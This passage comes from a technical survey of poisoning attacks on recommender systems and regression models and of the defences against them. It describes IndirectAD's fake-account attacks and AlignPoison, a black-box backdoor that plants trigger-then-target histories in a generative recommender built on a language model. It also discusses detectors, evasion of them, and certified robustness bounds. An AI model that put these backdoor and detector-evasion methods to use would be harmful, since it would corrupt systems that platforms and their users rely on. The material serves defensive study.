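The effects are very small in absolute numbers. All the book figures are multiples of one in 1,050, so the target audience, a cluster of people with similar tastes, probably had 1,050 members. If so, five fake accounts put the book on the lists of four, one and five people, depending on the victim model. The game figures are multiples of one in 847 and correspond to seven, two and one people. Each user receives 20 of 20,679 books, so an average book has an HR@20 of about 0.1%, and the attack raised an invisible book to as much as five times the average exposure. On the film data, the gains of 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points cannot be distinguished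 from chance, because the clean models in two sets of runs, which should have scored the same, differed by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Doubling the number of fake users to ten gave more convincing results, raising the book's hit ratio to 1.14% for matrix factorisation and 0.76% for each autoencoder. Choosing the trigger by its existing popularity with the target audience gave 0.53%, 0.50% and 0.26%, so the indirect attack helped even with a cruder choice of trigger. The attack was weaker when the audience was a random third of the users, at 0.28% to 0.50%, because no single item appeals to everyone in a group with such varied tastes.

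Later tests in the same paper cast doubt on how much better IndirectAD is with the fewest fake accounts. These tests again used books, matrix factorisation and a random audience, and they report the variation between runs. With 0.05% fake users, IndirectAD reached 0.19% (give or take 0.05) and the attack of Tang and colleagues reached 0.15% (give or take 0.03), so the difference could be chance. The evidence for an advantage is much stronger with 0.1% fake users, where IndirectAD reached 0.74% and the older attack reached 0.31%. In the main comparison, the older attack had scored zero at both sizes under what appear to be the same conditions, and Mao and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

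### Recommenders that generate the next item

The recommenders discussed so far score every item and list the highest. A generative recommender instead generates its recommendations, much as a language model generates text. Each item has a semantic identifier, a short code derived from its description or video content. A metal clamp in one data set, for example, has the code 193-239-110. The model takes the codes of the items in a person's history, in order, and generates the code of the next item one part at a time. It keeps several of the most probable partial codes at each step to produce a ranked list of items.

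Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), a group that includes researchers at Meta, studied how easily an attacker can poison a generative recommender in *AlignPoison*. They note that large short-video platforms already use such systems. Their attack is a backdoor, because the attacker wants the target to appear only when the last item in a person's history is a popular trigger item. A seller of clamps, for instance, might want to reach people who have just looked at a well-known digital caliper. IndirectAD instead uses the trigger to help promote the target during training, after which the target can appear on anyone's list.

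The attacker can add false histories to the training data, see the catalogue, and query the recommender for its list after any history. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters, the item codes or real users' histories, so this is a black-box attack. Each false history consists of a few items, the trigger and then the target. Zhang and colleagues set the false histories at 0.5% or 1% of the training set. They call this the poisoning ratio, but it is the same quantity as the poisoning rate defined earlier.

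AlignPoison contributes a method for choosing the items before the trigger. It favors short sequences after which the unpoisoned recommender already suggests the trigger, because real people are likely to reach the trigger that way. It also favors items the recommender often shows, using that frequency as a rough guide to popularity. The attack then spreads the false histories over many good sequences instead of repeating the best one.

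The experiments used two Amazon product categories (industrial supplies and office products) and MicroLens, a collection of short videos. The triggers were the 20 most popular items, and the targets came from the least popular fifth. The victim was a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained to produce item codes. On test histories that end with the trigger, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of top-ten lists that contain the target, and report how many percentage points higher it is for the poisoned model than for the clean one. They label this increase ASR, although the abbreviation usually stands for attack success rate.

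| False histories | Rate | Industrial | Office | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, then the target | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 0.5% | 19.9 | 15.0 | 11.3 |
| AlignPoison | 0.5% | 36.7 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| Random items, trigger, target | 1% | 43.3 | 33.5 | 9.8 |
| AlignPoison | 1% | 52.4 | 33.9 | 23.0 |

Most of the effect on the product data comes from placing the trigger directly before the target. Placing the target after random items has almost no effect on these test histories. Choosing the earlier items carefully matters most when the attacker has few false histories. At a 1% poisoning rate, it added nine points on the industrial data and less than half a point on the office data. On the video data, by contrast, AlignPoison did about twice as well as random items at both rates and gained nothing from extra poison.

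A small amount of false data can change what the model recommends after a very popular item, because the target only has to outrank the other candidates for the last places on the list. If each training interaction counts as one history, 0.5% of the industrial data is about 184 false histories, or nine for each of 20 pairs of trigger and target. People who choose a popular item go on to many different things, and most of the thousands of items in the catalogue rarely or never come next. A target that follows the trigger nine times may therefore be among its more common successors.

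In one test case, a person's history was cutting oil, a digital angle gauge and the caliper. The poisoned model ranked the clamp first, while the clean model did not list it among its 50 candidates. Recommendations for histories that did not end with a trigger stayed about as accurate as before on the product data and became slightly worse on the videos. These accuracy results do not prove that the target appeared only after the trigger, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, because a few extra appearances elsewhere would barely affect accuracy.

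The attack also worked on a second language model with a billion parameters, although the gain on the video data was smaller, at 18.7 points compared with 13.6 for random items before the trigger. The comparisons with more elaborate rival attacks are less certain because two of those attacks, one using popular items and one using items that often occur with the target, have identical results at all five list lengths for 1% poison on the industrial data. This suggests a copying error, which would not affect the comparison with random items.

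### From stored data to working platforms

The published experiments did not test IndirectAD or AlignPoison on a working service. The live tests described earlier, such as those by Yang, Gong and Cai, targeted simpler systems. They show that real platforms have accepted false activity, but not that this activity would affect a neural recommender trained on it.

Mao and colleagues caution against treating their results as evidence about large commercial platforms. A real attacker would have to pay for accounts, give them plausible timing, and get past systems that look for bots and linked accounts. A surrogate trained on data from an unrelated service might also produce fake users that do not transfer. AlignPoison also requires the attacker to submit arbitrary histories and read the results, which few shopping sites let outsiders do. An attacker could imitate such a query by opening an account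 and clicking through the items in the history. This might be practical, because the attack on the video data did nearly as well with 100 queries as with the full search.

Both studies also dropped items with fewer than five recorded interactions from the shopping data, which excludes most new products. Sellers have an obvious reason to promote new products, and these have little genuine data to counteract false records, so the tests may understate how easily an attack could promote them. On the other hand, commercial systems usually apply further rules to the model's output, such as stock checks or limits on repeated sellers, which could keep a promoted item off the page.

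The share of fake users may be a poor guide to what an attack needs on a larger platform. In LightGCN's formula, a fake user's influence depends on how many people chose the shared items and how many items each person chose, not on the total number of users. Ten fake accounts could therefore matter as much among rarely chosen items on a huge platform as in a small data set, while ten thousand might have little effect among bestsellers. Some attackers can get that many accounts, as the Romanian election case shows.

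Tests on stored data also end when the model produces its recommendations. On a live service, some users would click on the promoted item, and those genuine clicks would enter the next round of training. A small initial boost could then grow without more fake accounts, or fade if users ignored the item. A platform could safely study the attack's effect on recommendations by adding false histories to a copy of its logs and retraining its production model on that copy, without showing users the results. Measuring how users respond would require showing the promoted item to a limited group.

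## Detecting fake users and training recommenders to resist them

A fake user leaves a list of ratings, so a recommender's defender has more to examine than the single residual per record that TRIM and similar defences use. Wang and colleagues divide recommender defences into filtering, which removes suspicious data before training, and robust training, which limits the harm from any false data that remains.

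### Features of a rating profile

A fake user has to give the target item a top rating, which usually differs from what other people gave it. Rating deviation from mean agreement (RDMA) measures this kind of disagreement over the set $I_u$ of items that user $u$ has rated:

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{o_i}$$

Here $r_{ui}$ is the user's rating of item $i$, $\bar r_i$ is the item's average rating and $o_i$ is its number of ratings. Dividing by $o_i$ gives more weight to disagreement over rarely rated items, which are the ones a seller is likely to promote.

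RDMA works best against a single fake user. Suppose an item has four real ratings of 3 stars. If one fake user gives it 5 stars, the average rises to 3.4, and the item adds 0.32 to the sum in that user's RDMA. If 51 fake users give it 5 stars, the average rises to 4.85 across 55 ratings, and the item adds only 0.003 to each fake user's sum. It adds 0.034 to the sum for each of the four real reviewers, so they look more deviant than the attackers on this item.

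Fang and colleagues use RDMA with four other features from earlier work. WDA is the RDMA sum without the division by $|I_u|$, so it grows with the number of items rated. WDMA gives rarely rated items even more weight. (The printed formula divides by $\sigma_i^2$, but $o_i^2$ would fit the description better.) MeanVar is the average squared deviation, regardless of how many ratings an item has. FMTD is the gap between the user's top ratings and the average of their other ratings. The gap is 1.4 for a fake user who gives the target 5 stars and the filler items an average of 3.6. However, many real users also have a few favourites and give the rest middling ratings.

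### What happens when a detector removes accounts

Fang and colleagues trained a nearest-neighbour classifier to detect fake users, using 150 fake and 150 normal users as labelled examples. It compares an account's five features with those of the examples and assigns the majority label among the closest ones. They then removed every account it flagged and recomputed the recommendations. The table shows the results for their optimised attack on randomly chosen target items.

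| Data set | Attack size | Fake users missed | Real users flagged | HR@10 without detector | HR@10 with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 0.5% | 16% | 4.8% | 0.0040 | 0 |
| Films | 1% | 39% | 4.7% | 0.0069 | 0.0024 |
| Films | 3% | 46% | 4.8% | 0.0134 | 0.0066 |
| Films | 5% | 42% | 4.9% | 0.0168 | 0.0109 |
| Videos | 0.5% | 19% | 7.3% | 0.0323 | 0.0064 |
| Videos | 1% | 22% | 7.3% | 0.0625 | 0.0197 |
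| Videos | 3% | 34% | 7.3% | 0.1828 | 0.1028 |
| Videos | 5% | 50% | 7.3% | 0.2966 | 0.1788 |

At an attack size of 3% on the video data, the detector catches about 101 of 152 fake users. It also removes about 368 of the 5,073 real users, so nearly four in five of the removed accounts belong to real people. With the detector, the hit ratio still reaches 0.103 (about 480 of the remaining real users), compared with 0.183 (about 930 of all real users) without it.

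Real users outnumber fake ones so heavily that even a small error rate among them produces most of the flagged accounts. If $s$ is the attack size, $m$ the share of fake users missed and $f$ the share of real users flagged, the share of flagged accounts that are fake is

$$\frac{s\,(1-m)}{s\,(1-m)+f}$$

At a 3% attack size, the detector could flag at most 2% of real users if half of the removed accounts are to be fake. The problem gets worse as attacks get smaller. The IndirectAD experiments used 0.05% fake users. At that size, a detector with the error rates in the 0.5% video row would remove about 180 accounts for every fake one.

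People whose accounts the detector removes lose their personalised recommendations. Fang and colleagues suggest showing them popular items instead. The removals also changed the remaining users' recommendations. With no attack, the average hit ratio of the randomly chosen videos fell from 0.0019 to 0.0008. The test did not measure whether the remaining users' recommendations got worse.

The fake users that the detector missed were also more effective than expected for their number. About 51 remained among 4,705 real users, an attack size of 1.1%, and achieved a hit ratio of 0.103. Without a detector, a 1% attack achieved only 0.063. One possible reason is that the detector also removed real ratings that supported competing videos. Another is that the figures are averages, and the detector may have missed nearly all the fake users for some targets and caught nearly all of them for others.

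The detector was trained on fake users from the same attack it was then tested against, an important advantage that a platform would rarely have. However, the detector used only ratings, while a platform can also check IP addresses, timing and links between accounts.

Larger attacks were generally harder to detect. Fang and colleagues suggest this is because larger groups of fake users have more varied patterns. It may also be because, as in the RDMA example, a large enough group of fake users changes the average that the detector compares them with, much as false points shift a regression line.

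### Detection without labelled examples

Unsupervised detectors don't need examples of fake users. Some cluster similar accounts and look for unusual clusters, since accounts that an attacker creates by one procedure may have similar profiles. Others use a graph linking users to the items they chose. A 2015 method called Catch the Black Sheep, or Fraudulent Action Propagation, starts with a few suspicious accounts. It passes suspicion to the items those accounts chose, then to other users of the same items, and repeats this many times.

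Mao and colleagues tested this method against IndirectAD, the attack that promotes a target through a second, easier item. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake user gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. The highest AUC was 0.22, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

An AUC of 0.22 means that the method ranks a fake user below a real one 78% of the time, so reversing the scores would give an AUC of 0.78. The fake users are therefore still distinguishable from real ones, and the method fails because it measures the wrong kind of difference. A defender would need some labelled examples of this attack to learn that the scores should be reversed, and the reversed scores would presumably miss the attacks that the method was built to detect.

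Mao and colleagues also built a detector that exploits a weakness of IndirectAD, which gives every fake user both the trigger item and the target. The detector counts how often each pair of items occurs together in the whole data set, then averages these counts over all the pairs in a user's profile. It is not given the pair the attacker chose. The attacker can respond by putting both items in only some of the fake profiles. The results below are for matrix factorisation on the book data, with ten fake users (0.1%) or five (0.05%).

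| Attack | Fake users with both items | HR@20 at 0.1% | AUC at 0.1% | HR@20 at 0.05% | AUC at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | – | 0.31% | 0.60 | 0.15% | 0.55 |
| IndirectAD | 100% | 0.74% | 0.72 | 0.19% | 0.67 |
| IndirectAD | 70% | 0.55% | 0.67 | 0.27% | 0.56 |
| IndirectAD | 50% | 0.61% | 0.72 | 0.20% | 0.59 |
| IndirectAD | 30% | 0.40% | 0.61 | 0.20% | 0.59 |

With ten fake users, the attacker can lower the AUC from 0.72 to 0.61 by giving up almost half of the hit ratio. With five, detection becomes harder at no measurable cost to the attack, although a result based on five accounts is fragile. (The settings of 30% and 50% appear to give the same number of profiles after rounding, which would explain their identical AUCs.)

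Even an AUC of 0.72 would be of little practical use here, because on average 28% of real users would look more suspicious than a given fake one. A platform that checked accounts starting with the most suspicious would have to go through thousands of readers to find ten fake accounts.

AlignPoison, the attack on generative recommenders, was also hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues tested Fraudulent Action Propagation with a threshold that flags 1% of clean users. It caught between 0% and 1.2% of the injected users, depending on the data set, the poisoning rate and how they built the graph. Flagging accounts at random would catch about 1%. They started the method from five accounts chosen by activity, profile size and item rarity. AlignPoison's false histories have at most four items, so few of the injected users may have been close to those accounts. The results are for a single threshold,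 so they don't show whether reversing the scores would have worked better, as it would against IndirectAD.

A second detector did somewhat better. It measures how far the trained model's internal representation of a history lies from those of clean histories, allowing for how much the clean ones vary. Its AUC was 0.64 to 0.71 for AlignPoison and 0.88 to 0.94 for false histories built from popular items. The lower AUC for AlignPoison makes sense because the attack picks sequences to which the clean recommender already assigns high probability.

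AlignPoison makes each target item repeatedly follow the same popular item, a pattern that neither detector directly measures. In the video data, each target appears one to five times before the attack. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, it gains about nine more appearances, all directly after the same popular video. A platform could look for items that suddenly begin to follow a popular one. Mao and colleagues suggest a similar check on pairs of items, especially pairs with an unpopular member. The check has to measure changes over time, because in sparse data a single coincidence can also make two items seem strongly linked. In the book data, which has 21,965 users, two books with five readers each and one shared reader already occur together about 880 times as often as chance would predict.

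### GraphRfi

*GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduces GraphRfi, a system that reduces the influence of suspicious accounts rather than removing them, since some may be genuine. It trains a graph neural recommender and a fraud classifier together, and each uses the other's results.

The recommender starts with features of each user's behaviour, including how varied their ratings are, the time between their first and last rating, the number of helpful votes they received from others, and the length of their reviews and username. A graph neural network combines these features with the user's ratings and neighbours to predict the user's ratings. A large total error in these predictions counts as evidence of fraud.

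The classifier combines that error with the rest of what the model knows about the user and estimates the probability $q_u$ that the account is fake. In outline, the recommender then minimises

$$\sum_u (1-q_u)\sum_{i\in I_u}(r_{ui}-\hat r_{ui})^2$$

where $\hat r_{ui}$ is the predicted rating. An account with a 90% probability of fraud keeps a tenth of its influence. A real person whom the classifier wrongly suspects still contributes something to the model, which reduces the harm from false alarms that made the 2018 detector so costly.

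GraphRfi's designers reported that it predicted ratings more reliably than the leading recommenders of the time under several kinds of shilling attack. However, an attack can still promote its target when predictions are accurate on average, because the target is only one item among thousands. Prediction error may also be a weak sign that a user is fake, because a fake user with ten realistic filler ratings stands out on only one rating in eleven, and the model predicts that rating more accurately as the attack succeeds.

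*Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) presents metaC, an attack on GraphRfi that promoted target items effectively even with a small budget. The paper also proposes a replacement for GraphRfi, the Posterior-Detection Recommender, which treats the labels in the training data as uncertain and estimates the probability that each user is really fake.

The replacement suggests a likely cause of the weakness. GraphRfi's classifier learns from labelled users, and an undetected fake account is labelled normal in the training data. The classifier learns to treat the account as normal, so the account's ratings regain their full influence. This problem would not appear in a test where the training labels already identify the attackers.

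### Training against disturbances

Adversarial training tries to make the recommender less sensitive to false data without deciding who is fake. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR), from 2018, disturbs the model's parameters $\theta$ during training. These parameters are the vectors for users and items. In simplified form, it solves

$$\min_\theta\Big[\mathcal L(\theta)+\mu\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal L(\theta+\Delta)\Big]$$

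The inner maximisation finds the disturbance $\Delta$, of size at most $\varepsilon$, that harms the recommendations most. The outer minimisation then looks for parameters that work well both with and without $\Delta$, and $\mu$ sets the balance between the two cases. A model trained this way should keep its rankings when its vectors shift slightly.

*Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) objects that small changes to parameters do not match how poisoning works. To see why this matters, suppose matrix factorisation is simplified so that each item has one learned number, which is also its predicted rating for every user. With a penalty of strength 1, this number is the sum of the item's ratings divided by one more than their count. An attacker adds 51 ratings of 5 stars.

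| Item | Prediction before | Prediction after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular: 400 ratings of 4 stars | 3.99 | 4.10 | 0.11 |
| Unpopular: 4 ratings of 2 stars | 1.60 | 4.70 | 3.10 |

Training against shifts of up to 0.5 would protect the popular item but not the unpopular one. To withstand a shift of 3.1 on a five-star scale, the model would have to treat almost every difference between items as unreliable, and its recommendations would no longer be personalized. *Towards Robust Recommendation* notes that the strength of the disturbance is hard to control during training.

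*Improving the Shortest Plank* (2024) points out that an attack usually affects only a minority of users. Training with equally large disturbances for everyone, to prepare for the worst case, can therefore worsen recommendations for people who were never at risk. The paper proposes adversarial training that accounts for how vulnerable each user is. The defender must then estimate that vulnerability, and an attacker would have a reason to target people whom the estimate rates as safe.

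In 2021, Wu and colleagues proposed adversarial poisoning training (APT), a method closer to real poisoning. The defender adds simulated users and chooses their ratings to reduce the model's training error. These users strengthen the patterns already in the data, so an attacker needs more fake users to change those patterns.

In the example above, if the defender adds 50 simulated users who give the unpopular item 2 stars, in line with its real ratings, the same attack raises the prediction to 3.42 instead of 4.70. This assumes the defender chooses the simulated ratings before the attack. If the 51 fake ratings are already in the data, the ratings that best fit the item are close to 5 stars, and adding 50 simulated users who give it 5 stars would raise the prediction from 4.70 to 4.84. In a full model, other items and users would also affect the choice of simulated ratings, so the effect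 might be smaller. The example still suggests that APT is least reliable for items with more fake ratings than real ones, such as the unpopular items that attackers often promote.

The published tests of IndirectAD and AlignPoison don't include either kind of adversarial training. Mao and colleagues list it as future work. Their attack could be hard for adversarial training to resist, because five or ten fake accounts barely change the data as a whole and concentrate their effect on one pair of items.

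### Language models as auditors

Most of these defences ignore what the items are. Watercolour paper, a brush and an easel make sense as one person's purchases, but a user who buys the brush, cutting oil and a toddler's car seat may be fake, with filler items picked at random. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to make this kind of judgement from item titles and descriptions.

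SemanticShield first selects suspicious users with behavioural criteria that take little compute, then uses a small language model to check whether each user's choices make sense together. The researchers trained this model by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good judgements. They report that the system was effective against six representative attacks and against attack methods it had not seen.

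A second check could greatly reduce the 2018 detector's false alarms. If a language model reviewed the 469 accounts flagged in the video example and judged nine in ten of both the fake and the real ones correctly, the platform would remove about 91 fake users and 37 real ones. The model would mistakenly clear about ten fake users, and it could not catch the 51 that the detector missed, because it would review only flagged accounts.

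Success on unseen attack methods is encouraging, but weaker evidence than a test against an attacker who knows about the audit. Such an attacker could choose filler items that go well together, perhaps with the help of another language model. IndirectAD's pairing of paper and brush already looks natural. So does a history of workshop tools ending in a metal clamp, which resembles one of AlignPoison's test cases. Neither attack was designed to fool a language model. The AlignPoison paper cites LoRec, a 2024 defence that uses a language model to protect recommenders that learn from the order of people's choices, but does not test the attack against it.

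Attackers have also begun to use generative models. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao and Yin, 2025) creates fake users with a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into a realistic profile. The attacker can control how strongly the profile promotes the target item. On three data sets and five recommenders, this attack promoted items more strongly than earlier attacks did and was harder to detect.

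Vo and Nguyen (2026), in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems*, go further by coordinating the fake users. A central program directs a group of software agents that switch roles and adapt the campaign to different kinds of recommender. In tests, the attack promoted the target more than earlier attacks with the same budget, did less harm to ordinary recommendations and made detectors less effective. SemanticShield appeared a year earlier, so its published tests could not have included this attack.

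Coordinated fake accounts may be particularly hard to catch with detectors that score one account at a time. A group can spread its suspicious choices across profiles so that no single profile contains them all, much as IndirectAD's relaxed version puts the trigger and target together in only some accounts. Vo and Nguyen conclude that defences may need to look for adaptive campaigns as well as isolated fake profiles. A platform has some advantages here because it can see when accounts were opened and which devices they share. Most of these studies use public rating data, which includes neither.

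## Defences with provable limits on damage

A defence that withstands every published attack may still fail against a new one, but a proof can cover all attacks within a stated budget, including those by an attacker who knows the defence. TRIM's theorem is such a proof, but it bounds only the average error on part of the clean data. Other results bound how far the fitted model can be from the true one if the clean data meet certain conditions. Other work drops those conditions and certifies single outputs, such as one house's predicted price or one user's recommendations.

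### Bounding the error of the fitted model

Most of these proofs for linear regression rely on the fact that shifting a mean with a small share of false points also increases the variance. If an attacker controls a share $\varepsilon$ of the data, the poisoning rate, then moving the mean by $\delta$ in some direction requires false points about $\delta/\varepsilon$ away on average. These add about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2=\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance in that direction. If the clean variance is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, a defender can look for a direction with far more variance and discard the most extreme points along it. To avoid this, the attacker has to keep $\delta$ below roughly $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, however many features there are.

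Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*, applied this idea to regression. When the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average of $y\,x$ over clean records equals the true weight vector $\beta$, so a robust estimate of a mean gives a robust estimate of the weights. Their attacker sees all the data and replaces any share $\varepsilon$ of it. They assume normally distributed features, a truly linear relationship, and normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ that is independent of the features. Given roughly $d/\varepsilon^2$ records for $d$ features, their estimate $\hat\beta$ satisfies, with high probability,

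$$\|\hat\beta-\beta\|_2\le C\,\sigma\,\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$$

for some constant $C$. This improves on $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ because normal data contain few extreme values, so the attacker has less room to hide false ones. No method can guarantee an error below the order of $\sigma\varepsilon$, even with unlimited data.

If the defender doesn't know the covariances between features, the method needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ more records. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid this quadratic growth in $d$. According to the summary in *RobustLDS* (2026), a 2023 algorithm removed the logarithm from the bound for features with known covariance when the attacker only adds points.

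In *Robust Linear Regression*, Bakshi and Prasad (2020) replaced the assumption of a normal distribution with a weaker condition called hypercontractivity. It limits the higher moments of the features, up to order $k$, so that extreme values are rare in every direction. Their estimate's MSE exceeds the best possible MSE by a fraction of order $\varepsilon^{2-2/k}$ if the noise is independent of the features, and $\varepsilon^{2-4/k}$ if it depends on them. Both rates match the best that any method can achieve. With $k=4$ and a 20% poisoning rate, these expressions equal 0.09 and 0.2, before multiplying by an unstated constant. The number of records the method needs is a power of $d$, with an exponent that grows with $k$, and the running time is a power of the number of records.

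Bounded variance alone is provably not enough to limit the damage, even if the clean points lie exactly on a line. Suppose a feature is 0 except in a share $\varepsilon$ of records, where it is $\pm1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so that its variance is 1. By replacing those records, an attacker can make data from the line $y=x$ look exactly like honest data from the line $y=-x$.

Real tables often contain features like this. A yes/no field that is "yes" in 1% of records has a fourth moment about 98 times its squared variance, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The theorem can still apply, but with a much larger constant. Real relationships may also be curved, and errors in house prices usually grow with the price. Sample size is another obstacle. The house data used to test TRIM has 275 features, so $d/\varepsilon^2$ is already 6,875 at a 20% rate, but those tests had 467 clean training records.

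Even when the assumptions hold, the bounds allow stealthy attacks. In the calculated example based on the attack by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, 30% of the records lay $\sigma$ above the true line and raised the undefended fit by $0.30\,\sigma$. This shift equals $\sigma\varepsilon$, the order of error that no defence can rule out.

Proofs also exist for non-parametric regression, which predicts from nearby training records instead of fitting one formula. *Robust Nonparametric Regression under Poisoning Attack* (2023) identifies conditions under which poisoning raises the overall error by at most a constant factor. But its initial estimate fails where the attacker concentrates false records in a small region, much as TRIM failed on the rare genetic variant. Methods of this kind also generally assume that the true response changes gradually, but house prices, for example, can jump at a school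 district's boundary.

Some database indexes use a regression to locate keys. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (2026) computes a worst-case limit on the damage that false keys can do to an undefended model of this kind. The limit is useful because the most damaging false keys are next to genuine ones, where Huber regression and RANSAC have trouble detecting them.

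### SEVER

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, turned the argument about variance into a filter for any model that trains by following gradients:

1. Train the model on the current data.
2. Compute each point's gradient, which shows how that point pulls on the model's parameters, and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which the gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the squared length of its gradient along $v$.
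5. Remove the points with the highest scores and repeat.

In linear regression, a point's gradient is its residual times its features. SEVER can therefore catch a high-leverage point that fits well. In the eight-point example, a filter based on residuals would keep the false point at $(10,\,0)$, but SEVER gives that point a score of 1.69, and no clean point scores above 0.19.

SEVER, like TRIM, fails on the rare-variant example, in which five false records outnumber four genuine carriers. After the initial fit, each carrier scores 0.40 and each false record 0.25. A filter that removes the highest-scoring records first therefore discards the carriers.

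The main theorem assumes that the clean gradients have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, at every parameter setting. With probability at least 0.9, SEVER then stops where the slope of the true loss is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus any training error. For linear regression with independent noise of variance 1 and features with bounded fourth moments, the learned weights are within order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the true weights. The proof of this result assumes about $d^5/\varepsilon^2$ records, or 40 trillion for the house data at a 20% poisoning rate. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that real gradients often vary strongly in a few directions, which weakens the guarantee.

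SEVER was tested with ridge regression on drug-discovery data with 3,084 training records and 410 features. The attacker tried to make the model predict zero for everything. Ridge regression without a constant term does this when $\sum_i x_iy_i=0$, so the attacker added records that brought this sum to zero. With a poisoning ratio of 10%, SEVER's MSE was 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the clean model and 1.51 to 2.33 for the other defences. Most of those defences did worse than removing nothing, because they discarded mainly genuine records. SEVER's error stayed fairly low even when the attacker tuned the false records against it.

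These experiments used a simpler filter than the one in the theorem, which picks a random cut-off and stops when the variance is low enough. The simpler filter ran four rounds and removed a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the data each time, so it required the amount of poison as an input. It later gave little protection in the 2026 tests of stealthy attacks on linear models.

### Certifying one prediction

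Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, make no assumptions about how the clean data are distributed. They split the training set into $T$ separate parts, with $T$ odd, train a model on each part and output the median prediction. If $m$ of the models predict at or below some limit, the median stays there after any

$$R=m-\left\lceil \frac{T}{2}\right\rceil$$

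insertions or deletions of training records, where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose 11 models estimate the price of a flat and eight of them predict at most £300,000. The median is the sixth-lowest prediction. If an attacker pushes two of the eight above the limit, six remain at or below it, and so does the median. If the attacker pushes up three, only five remain, and the median may exceed the limit. The formula gives $8-6=2$. To certify a range, the defender does the same calculation for the lower limit and takes the smaller result.

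The proof requires a fixed rule that assigns each record to a part based only on that record's content. One inserted or deleted record then affects only one model, however extreme its values. Changing a record in place counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part, so a single change would use up this example's allowance of two. The guarantee covers removing records as well as adding them, so an owner can compute it on data that may already contain poison. If at most two records are false, the median would still have been within the limit without them.

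The formula pessimistically assumes that one record can move a model's prediction anywhere. If each model needed at least two changes to cross the limit, an attacker would have to make six changes to move three models, and the certified number would rise from two to five. Hammoudeh and Lowd establish that a model needs at least two changes by retraining it repeatedly, leaving out one record at a time. This works only for deletions, because nobody can list every record that an attacker might insert.

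They also let the models' training sets overlap. A simpler method they tried outputs the median response of the $k$ nearest training records, and the same formula applies to it with $T=k$. They tested these methods on five regression data sets and one set of emails for spam classification. A prediction counted as certified only if it was guaranteed to stay close to the true value.

| Data set | Training records | Features | Allowed error |
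|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, Ames | 2,600 | 253 | 15% |
| House prices, Austin | 12,000 | 315 | 15% |
| Diamond prices | 48,000 | 26 | 15% |
| Temperature | 308,000 | 140 | 3 °C |
| Life expectancy | 2,600 | 204 | 3 years |

On the Ames and life expectancy data, the best ensemble certified half of the test predictions against deletion of 1% of the training set. Because this ensemble used the extra stability from the retraining check, its guarantee does not cover added false records, which most poisoning attacks use. The nearest-neighbour method, whose guarantee also covers insertions, certified 30% of the Ames predictions against changes to 4% of the data.

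Accuracy limits how much these methods can certify. To withstand 26 insertions, or 1% of the Ames data, an ensemble whose models train on separate parts of the data needs at least 53 models, each learning from about 49 houses with 253 features. In the experiments, dividing the data into the most parts reduced the ensembles' best accuracy by up to 28%. The nearest-neighbour method needs at least 209 neighbours to withstand changes to 4% of the Ames data, and the median price of 209 houses is a crude estimate for an unusual house.

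Newer work suggests that splitting the training data can reduce robustness. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) certified kernel ridge regression, used to classify handwritten digits, against an attacker who flips labels. With strong regularisation, the ensemble withstood 356 flips when the data was split into 12 parts, but only 82 when it was split into 1,200. A single model trained on all the data had higher certified accuracy than the ensemble. These results do not cover added records or numeric predictions.

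*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) avoids ensembles by tracking, at every training step, a range that contains all the parameter values an attacker could have produced. The method gave upper and lower bounds on the MSE of a small neural network that predicts household electricity use. The bounds remained informative even when the attacker could alter all 10,000 training records, because the method also limits the size of each change. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead seeks exact answers for ordinary training by treating training and attack as a single optimisation problem, which can become very slow to solve as the model and data grow.

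### Certifying a recommendation list

For recommenders, *PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) combines many models, each trained on a random subset of $s$ of the $n$ users. Each model recommends items to every user in its subset, with one item per user by default. PORE counts these recommendations as votes and shows each user the $N$ items with the most votes. The base recommender can be of any type.

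For each genuine user, the method computes a number $r$ such that at least $r$ items from a chosen set will appear in that user's top $N$ recommendations, whatever ratings $e$ fake users give. The chosen set can be the list the user would have seen without an attack, or the held-out items the user is known to have rated, in which case $r$ gives a lower limit on recommendation quality under attack.

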